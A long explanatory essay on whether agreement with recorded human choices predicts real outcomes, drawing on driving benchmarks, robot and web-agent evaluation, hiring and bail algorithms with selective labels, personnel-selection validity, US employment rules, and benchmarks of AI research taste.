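Newer open-loop tests don't only measure how far a plan is from the recorded path. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real driving recordings, simulates each plan for four seconds without reactions from other road users. Its score is

collision-free × on-road × (5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12.

The first two factors reduce the score, usually to zero, if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Time-to-collision measures whether the car keeps a safe margin, and progress measures how far it gets along its route. A plan can score well even if it differs from the human driver's, so the score is closer to a measure of results than of agreement with the driver.

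*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, where other cars react to the car being tested. Its driving score combines route completion with penalties, so a car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle gets 60 out of 100.

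| System | NAVSIM score | Progress part | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90 (*p* = 0.002). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about 2 of every 1,000 samples of this size. Progress alone has a rank correlation of 0.83, while the collision part has only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so that part could barely distinguish them.

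Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 (*p* = 0.43) between distance from the recorded path and the driving score. They used seven systems, not all of them among the eight, scored under rules that penalise slow driving more heavily. The figures listed in the paper instead give a correlation of about −0.14. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance should go with better driving, but both values are weak.

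A sample this small can show that a strong relationship is unlikely to be chance, but not that a relationship is absent. With seven systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, so a moderately useful measure would usually fail. Eight systems also leave wide uncertainty around the 0.90 correlation and can't establish that the full score is better than progress alone. The full score puts 3 of the 28 possible pairs in the wrong order, and progress puts 5 in the wrong order.

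Some of those errors may be noise. The driving score of a single system can vary by about 5 points between runs, and the top two systems are only 6 points apart. SafeDrive has the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it drops from third to fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the rules used to calculate these driving scores.

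A larger set of systems also gives little support for using distance from the expert's path to measure driving skill. *iPad* lists this distance and the Bench2Drive driving score for 11 systems, and the rank correlation between the two is about −0.26. Without AD-MLP, which is worst on both, the correlation is almost exactly zero. One version of UniAD stays closer to the expert's path than iPad does (an average distance of 0.73 metres compared with 0.97), but its driving score is 45.8 and iPad's is 65.0.

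Guo and colleagues also compared 20 checkpoints of their own system, saved at different points in training. Checkpoints with a higher safety-and-progress score, or a higher score for progress alone, tended to do better in closed-loop tests. Those that avoided more simulated collisions tended to do worse, perhaps because the other cars in the open-loop simulation could not react. Distance from the path correlated negatively with driving performance. The researchers present this as agreeing with earlier criticism of the measure, but distance from the path is an error, so it should fall as driving improves. Checkpoints from one system also resemble each other, so these 20 provide less information than 20 independent systems would.

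The 0.90 may not hold elsewhere either. When Aich and colleagues applied the NAVSIM score to their 82 variants in CARLA, it tracked the driving score less well than their uncertainty-weighted error did.

### Evidence in favour of open-loop scores

The best evidence that open-loop error can track driving performance comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study by the driverless-car company Waymo. The researchers trained models that shared one design but differed in size and amount of training. Models trained with more computing power predicted recorded movements more accurately and failed less often in closed-loop simulations, each of which lasted 30 seconds and required 300 decisions.

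The researchers argue that earlier studies found a weak link because they compared systems that differed in many ways at once. The Go networks that played GnuGo fit this explanation, since agreement tracked strength closely among networks that differed mainly in size.

Part of the link may come from how the Waymo study defines failure. A model fails if it causes a collision, or if it travels much further or much less far than the human driver did. A model that safely passes a slow lorry could therefore fail for travelling too far. This makes the closed-loop result partly another measure of agreement with the human driver, so it should improve as a model gets better at predicting people. A count of collisions alone would be a more independent check.

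### Robots and computer-use agents

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* describes an active debate in robotics too about whether lower open-loop error means better performance. Engineers face this question whenever they train a robot from demonstrations and have to choose a checkpoint. The quicker method is to pick the one with the lowest *validation loss*, meaning the smallest error in predicting the actions in demonstrations kept out of training. They can instead have the robot try the task many times with each checkpoint.

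Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can give the wrong answer when a few steps matter more than the rest. Suppose a robot arm takes 200 steps to pick up a cup, and only the five steps around the grasp need precision. Checkpoint A is off by 2 mm on most steps and by 1 mm at the grasp, so its average error is just under 2 mm. Checkpoint B is off by 1 mm on most steps and by 20 mm at the grasp, for an average of about 1.5 mm. B has the lower loss, but it never picks up the cup because its error at the grasp is too large.

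Squaring the errors would favour A here, because it gives large errors more weight. But in Codevilla and colleagues' driving tests, absolute error predicted driving performance better than squared error did. The right formula depends on the task, and an engineer can find it only by comparing candidate formulas with results on that task.

Aich and colleagues made such a comparison with small wheeled robots. Their uncertainty-weighted error, which had done best in simulation, also tracked performance best indoors, on short courses with traffic lights and toys crossing the path. On a longer outdoor route with uneven ground and pedestrians, however, the ordinary average error in steering and throttle tracked the driving score better.

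Agents that operate websites and phones raise the same problem. An evaluator can record a person doing a task, show the agent each saved screen, and count how often it chooses the person's next click or keystroke. This *step agreement* is an open-loop score. In a closed-loop test, the agent uses the site and the evaluator checks whether it completed the task.

Step agreement can underrate an agent that completes a task differently from the person it is compared with. Suppose a person books a train ticket in ten steps, choosing the outward date before the return date. An agent that enters the dates in the opposite order disagrees on both steps but makes the same booking. An agent that uses the search box where the person used a menu may disagree on several steps and still buy the right ticket.

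Step agreement can also be too generous. An agent that matches nine of the ten steps but never presses "confirm" scores 90 per cent without buying the ticket. If errors were independent and any single error made the task fail, an agent with 95 per cent agreement per step would complete a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time and a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time. On real websites, an agent can go back after opening the wrong menu but may not be able to undo paying for the wrong ticket, yet step agreement counts these errors equally.

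Saved screens also omit whatever the agent's own clicks would have produced, such as an error message or a half-completed form. But for many of these tasks, a closed-loop test is much cheaper and safer than it is for a car. The evaluator can set up a copy of the website, let the agent work, check the final booking and reset the copy for the next attempt.

### When a closed-loop test costs too much

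An evaluator who can't run every system can still improve the recorded data. Adding side-camera views nearly doubled the correlation in Codevilla and colleagues' study, and a developer can collect those views during ordinary driving. For a website agent, the evaluator can similarly record people correcting mistakes, such as leaving a wrong page or clearing a badly completed form.

If fixed recordings include maps and the positions of other road users, a safety-and-progress score has better evidence behind it than distance from the path, although that evidence comes from few systems. If they don't, an uncertainty-weighted error is still possible because it requires only the recording and access to the model. With either measure, comparisons are safest among versions of one design, and adding an input such as the previous action is a reason to distrust any gain.

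Even a small closed-loop budget is useful if the evaluator spends some of it on systems with poor open-loop scores. Suppose there is enough money to run six of 20 candidates. Running only the six with the best open-loop scores would never reveal a good driver with a poor score, so the evaluator could run the top four and two from further down, preferably ones built by different methods. If either of the two drives better than the leaders, the open-loop ranking is not a safe basis for rejecting the other 14.

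## Hiring and admissions: when outcomes exist only for those chosen

An employer can't see how rejected applicants would have done in the job, because they go elsewhere. By contrast, a developer who doubts a driving benchmark can run a low-ranked system in a simulator and watch how it drives.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, and 300 of them would do well if hired. The firm's recruiters hired 200, of whom 120 did well. The firm now wants to automate the decision, so it scores several rules by how often each one matches the recruiters' decisions on the same applications.

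| Rule | Agreement with recruiters | People hired | Good hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 100% | 200 | 120 |
| Better rule | 80% | 200 | 150 |
| Hire 200 at random | about 68% | 200 | about 60 |
| Reject everyone | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Half of the better rule's 200 hires are people the recruiters rejected, and it turns down 100 people they hired, so it disagrees with the recruiters about 200 people. A rule that rejects everyone also disagrees with them about 200 people, the ones they hired, so it gets the same score as the best rule in the table.

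Agreement with past hiring decisions is a worse measure of skill when the employer is more selective. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a large American company whose recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés. A program that rejected everyone would agree with those recruiters about 95 per cent of the time. Requiring every program to select the same number of applicants prevents this, but a program that copied the recruiters perfectly would still score higher than one that chose better applicants.

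### Why the records cannot settle it

The natural alternative is to count good hires, but the firm knows only how the people it hired turned out. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which outcome data exist only for the cases that past decision-makers chose.

Suppose the recruiters and the better rule agreed on 100 people, and 80 of them did well. The other 40 of the recruiters' 120 good hires then came from the 100 people only the recruiters chose. The firm never hired the 100 people only the rule chose, so the rule's total could be anywhere from 80 to 180 good hires, a range that includes the recruiters' 120. The rule is better if more than 40 of those 100 people would have done well. In this example 70 would have, but the firm can't tell that from its records.

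The firm could estimate how rejected applicants would have performed from the people it hired with similar applications. This works if the recruiters had no useful information beyond the applications. But suppose they hired applicants with poor grades only when a phone call had impressed them, and those few did well. A model trained on the grades but not the calls would predict that other applicants with poor grades would also do well, and would recommend them even if they hadn't impressed the recruiters.

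The firm can get the missing evidence by hiring some applicants on trial. It doesn't have to try out everyone, because only applicants on whom the rule and the recruiters disagree can change the comparison. If it hired a random 25 of the 100 people whom the rule chose and the recruiters rejected, about 17 or 18 would do well. The standard error of the success rate would be about nine percentage points, so a true rate of 40 per cent would be unlikely.

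### Lenient and strict reviewers

Past decisions sometimes contain something close to an experiment. Suppose a firm assigns applications at random to two reviewers. For every 1,000 applications, the strict reviewer hires 200 people and 120 do well, while the lenient reviewer hires 300 and 150 do well. Because assignment is random, the two groups of applicants should be alike, so about 30 of the lenient reviewer's 100 extra hires did well.

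The firm can now test a rule on the lenient reviewer's 300 hires without guessing anyone's outcome, because all 300 outcomes are known. The firm removes the 100 hires the rule ranks lowest. If 135 of the remaining 200 did well, the rule has done better than the strict reviewer, who had 120 successful hires at the same hiring rate. The test can't show whether the rule would identify good people whom even the lenient reviewer turned down.

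In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method on bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so the outcome is missing for everyone the judge jailed. The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict failures to appear, not the judges' decisions.

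The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and failures to appear were 9.9 per cent lower. By choosing which of the defendants released by the most lenient judges to jail, the model could have achieved the same reduction while jailing only 2.8 points more. If it had jailed 6.6 points more, failures to appear would have fallen by 20.1 per cent.

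The study's best-known figures are larger. With the same number of people in jail, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent, or it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more failures to appear. These figures cover all defendants, so they depend on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released. The comparison with lenient judges needs fewer assumptions and already shows that the judges' choices were a poor standard. A program scored on agreement with the judges would have lost points for jailing anyone they released. Yet they released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

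Judges may have aims other than getting defendants to court, such as preventing violence or keeping a parent at home. The researchers checked several kinds of crime and found that the model could reduce all of them at once, but court records contain no information about some aims.

### Two systems that learned from past applicants

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example of a program repeating past hiring patterns. A team began building it in 2014, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. It learned from patterns in CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

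By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that Amazon made the tool treat such words as neutral, but dropped it by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways.

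Besides being biased, the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut it down, according to Arab News, which carried the Reuters report. The press accounts include no agreement score and no comparison with later job performance. The case therefore shows how a program can pick up an old pattern, but we can't tell from it how much worse the program's choices were than the recruiters'.

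The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used GRADE, a system trained on past admissions decisions, to predict how likely its committee was to admit each graduate applicant (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2014). Reviewers saw the predictions and spent most of their time on borderline cases, which cut total reviewing time by at least 74 per cent.

Agreement is a reasonable measure if the aim is to save a committee time while reaching the decisions it would have reached anyway. But agreement doesn't show whether the admitted students went on to do good research. If earlier committees had wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant, GRADE would give similar applicants low scores, and reviewers would spend less time on them. Reviewers also saw the scores, which may have caused some of their later agreement with GRADE.

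The department stopped using GRADE in 2020. Critics had argued that it could reproduce past bias, and the university said the system had become difficult to maintain. Its withdrawal is therefore not evidence that its ratings of applicants were poor, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of those ratings with how the students did.

### A model that did better than the screeners

One field experiment appears to show the opposite. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied software engineer hiring at a large company. The company trained a program on four years of résumés to predict which applicants would receive an offer. The program scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer.

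The company guaranteed interviews to a randomly chosen half of these 800 candidates. For the other half, a human screener decided whom to interview, as usual. Interviewers did not know how each candidate had been selected or that an experiment was taking place.

Of every 100 candidates the program chose, about 50 would have had an interview anyway. Automatic selection added another 30, whom the screeners would have rejected, and the rest had withdrawn. Of those 30 extra candidates, 37 per cent passed their interviews, which produced about 11 extra offers. The extra candidates were 14 per cent more likely to pass than candidates whom both the program and the screeners would have chosen, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer.

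Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by how much code each engineer added and deleted. Lines of code are a crude proxy for an engineer's work, but the company did not reward people for them, so deliberate inflation is less likely.

Cowgill explains how a program could learn this from biased recruiters. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. The candidate with a conventional background has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the one with an unconventional background has a 60 per cent chance. The recruiter usually picks the conventional candidate but sometimes picks the other for no good reason. The company's data record only who received an offer, so a candidate who wasn't interviewed looks the same as one who failed.

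If the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate 30 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of unconventional candidates receive offers (0.3 × 0.6), compared with 14 per cent of conventional ones (0.7 × 0.2). A program trained on offers will then rank unconventional candidates higher. If the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate only 20 per cent of the time, the figures are 12 and 16 per cent, and the program will rank conventional candidates higher.

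| | Inconsistent recruiter | More consistent recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter picks the unconventional candidate | 30% | 20% |
| Recruiter's candidates who pass | 32% | 28% |
| Program trained on offers picks | Unconventional | Conventional |
| Program's candidates who pass | 60% | 20% |
| Program's agreement with recruiter | 30% | 80% |

In this example, the program improves on the recruiter only if the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate more than 25 per cent of the time. Below that, it does worse, because it repeats the bias and removes the lucky exceptions. Its agreement score is much higher when it does harm. Cowgill concludes more generally that engineers who avoid data their models fit poorly will also avoid the settings where a model could correct the most bias.

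A program trained to copy the recruiter's picks would choose the conventional candidate in both cases. This is why Cowgill's result doesn't contradict the worries about Amazon and GRADE. GRADE learned to predict the committee's decision, whereas Cowgill's program learned from the results of later interviews with other employees. Those interviews included some unconventional candidates because the screeners had been inconsistent enough to let them through. The program's largest gains came from the kinds of candidate that screeners had usually rejected but judged inconsistently. Averaging out the screeners' inconsistency may also have helped, as it does when an equation replaces the judge it was fitted to.

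The result still depends on fair interviews. If the interviewers had also marked down unconventional candidates, the offers would have contained that bias, and in Cowgill's model no amount of inconsistency among screeners can correct a large enough bias. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, also warns that data labelled by experts may be worse for training when the experts' choices vary too little.

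### Choosing some people in order to learn

An employer can also create variety on purpose by interviewing some applicants because it is unsure about them. Researchers call this *exploration*.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. A standard model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model ranked them by the top of the plausible range for that chance. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 20 per cent, with a plausible range of 18 to 22, and another has 17 per cent, with a range of 9 to 25. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploring model ranks the second higher. Interviewing the second applicant gives the exploring model more information about people with similar backgrounds.

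The models never chose anyone in practice, so the researchers faced selective labels and approached them in three ways.

- They looked only at applicants who had in fact been interviewed. Those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired. The recruiters' own preferences had almost no relation to who was hired, and the relation was slightly negative if anything.
- They estimated results for everyone by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the recruiters usually passed over. By this estimate, the firm would hire 32 per cent of the standard model's choices and 27 per cent of the exploring model's, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters'.
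- They used the random assignment of applications to lenient and strict screeners. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not using valuable information missing from the data.

The second approach would fail if recruiters knew something important that the data left out. That is less of a worry here than in most hiring, because these recruiters saw only the online application and never met the applicants. The third approach supports the assumption that they had no such knowledge.

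The exploring model gave up some immediate success in return for information. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3 per cent of its choices, compared with 4.2 per cent of the standard model's and 9.4 per cent of those the recruiters interviewed. Both models beat the recruiters on hiring rates while choosing very different groups, so raising the hiring rate does not by itself determine who gets an interview.

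These hiring rates measure whether applicants would satisfy the same firm's interviewers and accept its offer, not whether they would do the job well. The researchers also had performance ratings and promotion data for some hires. A model trained to mimic the recruiters' choices predicted these later results less well than the two models trained on hiring outcomes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and had already passed every stage of selection, but it is one of the few direct comparisons between imitating recruiters and predicting outcomes.

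### When managers overrule a test

The recruiters in that study had little information beyond the résumé. Managers who meet applicants in person know more, so they might be right to disagree with a program. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) examined this in *Discretion in Hiring*, with data from 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still ignore it.

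After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer. The researchers then counted how often managers hired a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they were using good private information.

Differences between workplaces could explain part of this, since an unpleasant workplace might both drive people away and force managers to make exceptions. The researchers also compared yellow applicants hired as exceptions with green applicants whom the same managers passed over and hired later. The green applicants stayed longer.

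Agreement with a reference tracked results in these firms, but the reference was a test built to predict how workers turn out, not a record of managers' past choices. Length of service is also only part of job performance. It matters a lot in a call centre that must train each replacement, but a mediocre employee can stay for years.

### Criterion validity and range restriction

Occupational psychologists have long judged selection tests by *criterion validity*, the correlation between test scores and a measure of job performance, called the criterion. They can judge a program that imitates recruiters the same way, by checking whether its scores predict performance. In a *predictive* study, applicants take the test and researchers measure their performance after some time in the job. In a *concurrent* study, current employees take the test and researchers measure their performance at about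 the same time.

Both designs face selective labels, because performance data exist only for people who got the job. If a firm hires only high scorers, their scores will be close together and will seem to predict little, even when the test separates good applicants from bad ones very well. This is *range restriction*. The usual correction is

ρ = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

Here *r* is the correlation among hires, ρ is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and *U* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among hires. Suppose the correlation among hires is 0.25, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 among applicants and 6 among hires. Then *U* is 1.67 and ρ is about 0.40. If the standard deviation among hires were 8.3, *U* would be 1.2 and ρ would be about 0.30.

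The formula assumes that the firm selected people on the test score, and that the relationship between score and performance is a straight line with equal scatter at every score. If managers chose people for some other quality missing from the data, the formula can give the wrong answer.

Most studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are themselves proxies. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Researchers correct for this disagreement by dividing a test's correlation with the ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32. The correction removes the effect of random disagreement but not of shared bias. If every supervisor overrates confident talkers, a test that selects confident talkers will look valid even after the correction.

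### How well do selection methods work?

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research, and employers and textbooks relied on its figures for more than two decades. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated many of them.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
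|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers using a fixed scheme. Structured interviews do well in both studies and rank first among these methods in the newer one. The two studies differ mainly in how much they correct for range restriction.

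Earlier researchers had often measured *U* in a limited set of predictive studies and applied it to concurrent ones as well. Sackett and colleagues argued that this inflated the results, because employees in a concurrent study usually got their jobs without taking the test, so their scores should be less restricted. They recommended correcting concurrent studies only when there is good evidence of how restricted the scores were.

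Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that employers may have selected those employees on something related to the test, such as education or an earlier interview. Range restriction can then still be large, in which case leaving out the correction would underestimate validity. Sackett and colleagues replied that uncertainty about the restriction does not justify a large correction taken from different studies.

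The choice of *U* greatly affects the estimated validity. If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the estimate is 0.32 with no correction for range restriction and about 0.46 with *U* at 1.5. Both estimates use data from the same employees and differ only because of an assumption about people who are missing from the data.

Newer studies give a lower validity for cognitive tests. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) combined 113 studies from this century and found a corrected validity of about 0.22. Changes in jobs could explain part of the fall, so the newer result does not settle the argument about the older data. An evaluator who reports a validity should therefore also give the uncorrected figure and the value and source of *U*.

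### AI interviews and later results

Researchers have recently begun using field experiments to judge AI interviews by what happened to applicants afterwards. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every case. AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still employed after 30 days.

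All three increases are measured among applicants, not among those hired. Starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the share of new workers who stayed for a month hardly changed. The AI interviews therefore let the firm hire more people without an obvious loss of quality, but the figures don't show that each new worker was better, and a month is a short time to judge a worker.

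*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment published by Monash University, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment of recorded interviews predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. Tracking later careers is a good way to avoid the selective-labels problem, because applicants whom one employer rejected still have outcomes to measure. But finding work depends partly on other employers' preferences, so if employers share a prejudice, an assessment can predict employment well by predicting that prejudice. Job performance would be a better check, though it would again be missing for people who found no work.

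Applicants who learn how such a system scores them may also change their answers to suit it, so its early results may not last.

### What US rules require

American employers may have to defend a selection method in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, covers *disparate impact*, in which a practice excludes members of one group disproportionately even if nobody intended it to. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular procedure has this effect, the employer must prove that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, puts the question more simply in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026): "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

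The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe three ways an employer can show that a selection procedure is related to the job. *Criterion validity* means that data link the procedure to important parts of job performance. *Content validity* means that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. *Construct validity* means that the procedure measures a trait that studies have shown to matter in the job.

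The Guidelines are now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from federal hiring rules, but kept the requirement that procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on a job analysis. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on July 31 and will probably have little practical effect on private employers.

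In July the EEOC withdrew an older rule on affirmative action. Its agenda also scheduled a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, that would rescind its interpretive guidance in the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the EEOC appears not to have issued the final rule.

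Rescission would remove the agency's instructions for proving validity, but the statute would still require that proof. As National Law Review points out, private plaintiffs could still sue, and courts might continue to find the Guidelines' principles persuasive. Some states and cities have their own rules, including mandatory bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The Justice Department would make the employer's task much easier. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the department's opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", a standard that former leaders of the enforcement agencies dispute. If courts keep the existing test, closely matching past recruiters' choices will probably not be enough by itself, because the employer would still have to show that those choices were related to job performance.

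## Judging research ideas: agreement with experts or results of experiments

A firm can learn within months whether a new employee is good, but it may take years to find out whether a research idea is good, and most ideas are never tried. Evaluators who want to know whether an AI model can tell good ideas from bad ones, an ability often called *research taste*, therefore have a strong reason to check whether its judgments match those of experienced researchers.

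Evaluators now score models against four kinds of evidence.

| Reference | What the model has to match | When the evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | Which of two proposals researchers like better | Within hours |
| The field's later work | The problems and methods researchers took up next | After some months |
| Acceptance or citations | Which journal took a paper, or how often others cited it | After months or years |
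| Measured results | Which idea worked better when someone tried it | After hours or years, and only for ideas someone tried |

Only measured results show how a research idea turned out. Preferences, later work, acceptance and citations all record people's choices, so a score against any of them measures agreement with those choices.

### What experts prefer

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and could change their scores.

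The researchers then checked how often members of one discussion pair had the same preference as members of the other pair. People choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only where researchers reported strong confidence. The 68 per cent figure comes from 65 comparisons, so its standard error is about six points.

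Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77 per cent of the time, but this figure is partly simulated because, for many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83 per cent.

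Anthropic's model Fable 5 matched the label on 60 per cent of pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and the human estimate by about nine. Fable 5 therefore probably did worse than the researchers, but the size of the gap is unclear.

Part of the gap has little to do with judging research. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that score and its overall score come from the same set-up, it scored only about 23 per cent on the other 18, where guessing would give 50. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although the scoring instructions asked researchers not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

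### The limit that disagreement sets

A flawless chess player's agreement score depends on how often the reference player was right. Disagreement among experts also limits any agreement score for research proposals, even though nobody knows which proposals are right.

Suppose most researchers would prefer one proposal in each pair, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if they both pick it or both pick the other one, so their rate of agreement is

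*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

A system that always picks the majority's favourite matches a single researcher's label with probability *p*. No system can do better unless it knows that researcher's personal habits. Solving for *p* gives the ceiling:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2.

If researchers agree 68 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 80 per cent. It falls to 62 per cent if they agree 53 per cent of the time, and rises to 87 per cent if they agree 77 per cent of the time.

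The ceiling is lower if researchers are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on others. If they are unanimous on 54 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two researchers agree 54 + 23 = 77 per cent of the time, and the best possible system also scores 77 per cent. The ceiling on TASTE is therefore probably between 77 and 87 per cent, if the researchers who supplied the labels resemble those who checked them. A model that scored 82 per cent could predict other researchers' preferences better than a typical researcher does, without being better at judging research.

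Filtering out the pairs on which experts disagree raises the highest agreement score possible and makes the remaining labels more reliable. But the test then covers only the easier choices, and a research group probably needs more help with the hard ones.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could settle. In 21 per cent, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease, so there may be no single right answer.

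Peer review has the same problem. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites 75.8 per cent agreement between the committees in 2021.

Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepts a quarter of submissions at random, they agree on 62.5 per cent of them. With 75.8 per cent agreement, they disagree on about 24.2 per cent, so each committee accepts about 12.1 per cent of submissions that the other rejects. That is nearly half of the papers each committee accepts.

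*Kappa* measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two committees in this example have a kappa of about 0.35. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an average of only 0.17 for individual reviewers across 48 studies.

### What the field worked on next

An evaluator can look at what experts chose to work on instead of asking for their opinions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026.

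Another language model compared each proposal's problem, motivation, approach and research plan with those of similar papers. Even papers from the same field rarely share an approach, so the researchers used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The models reached about 26 per cent of that level for the literature they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas.

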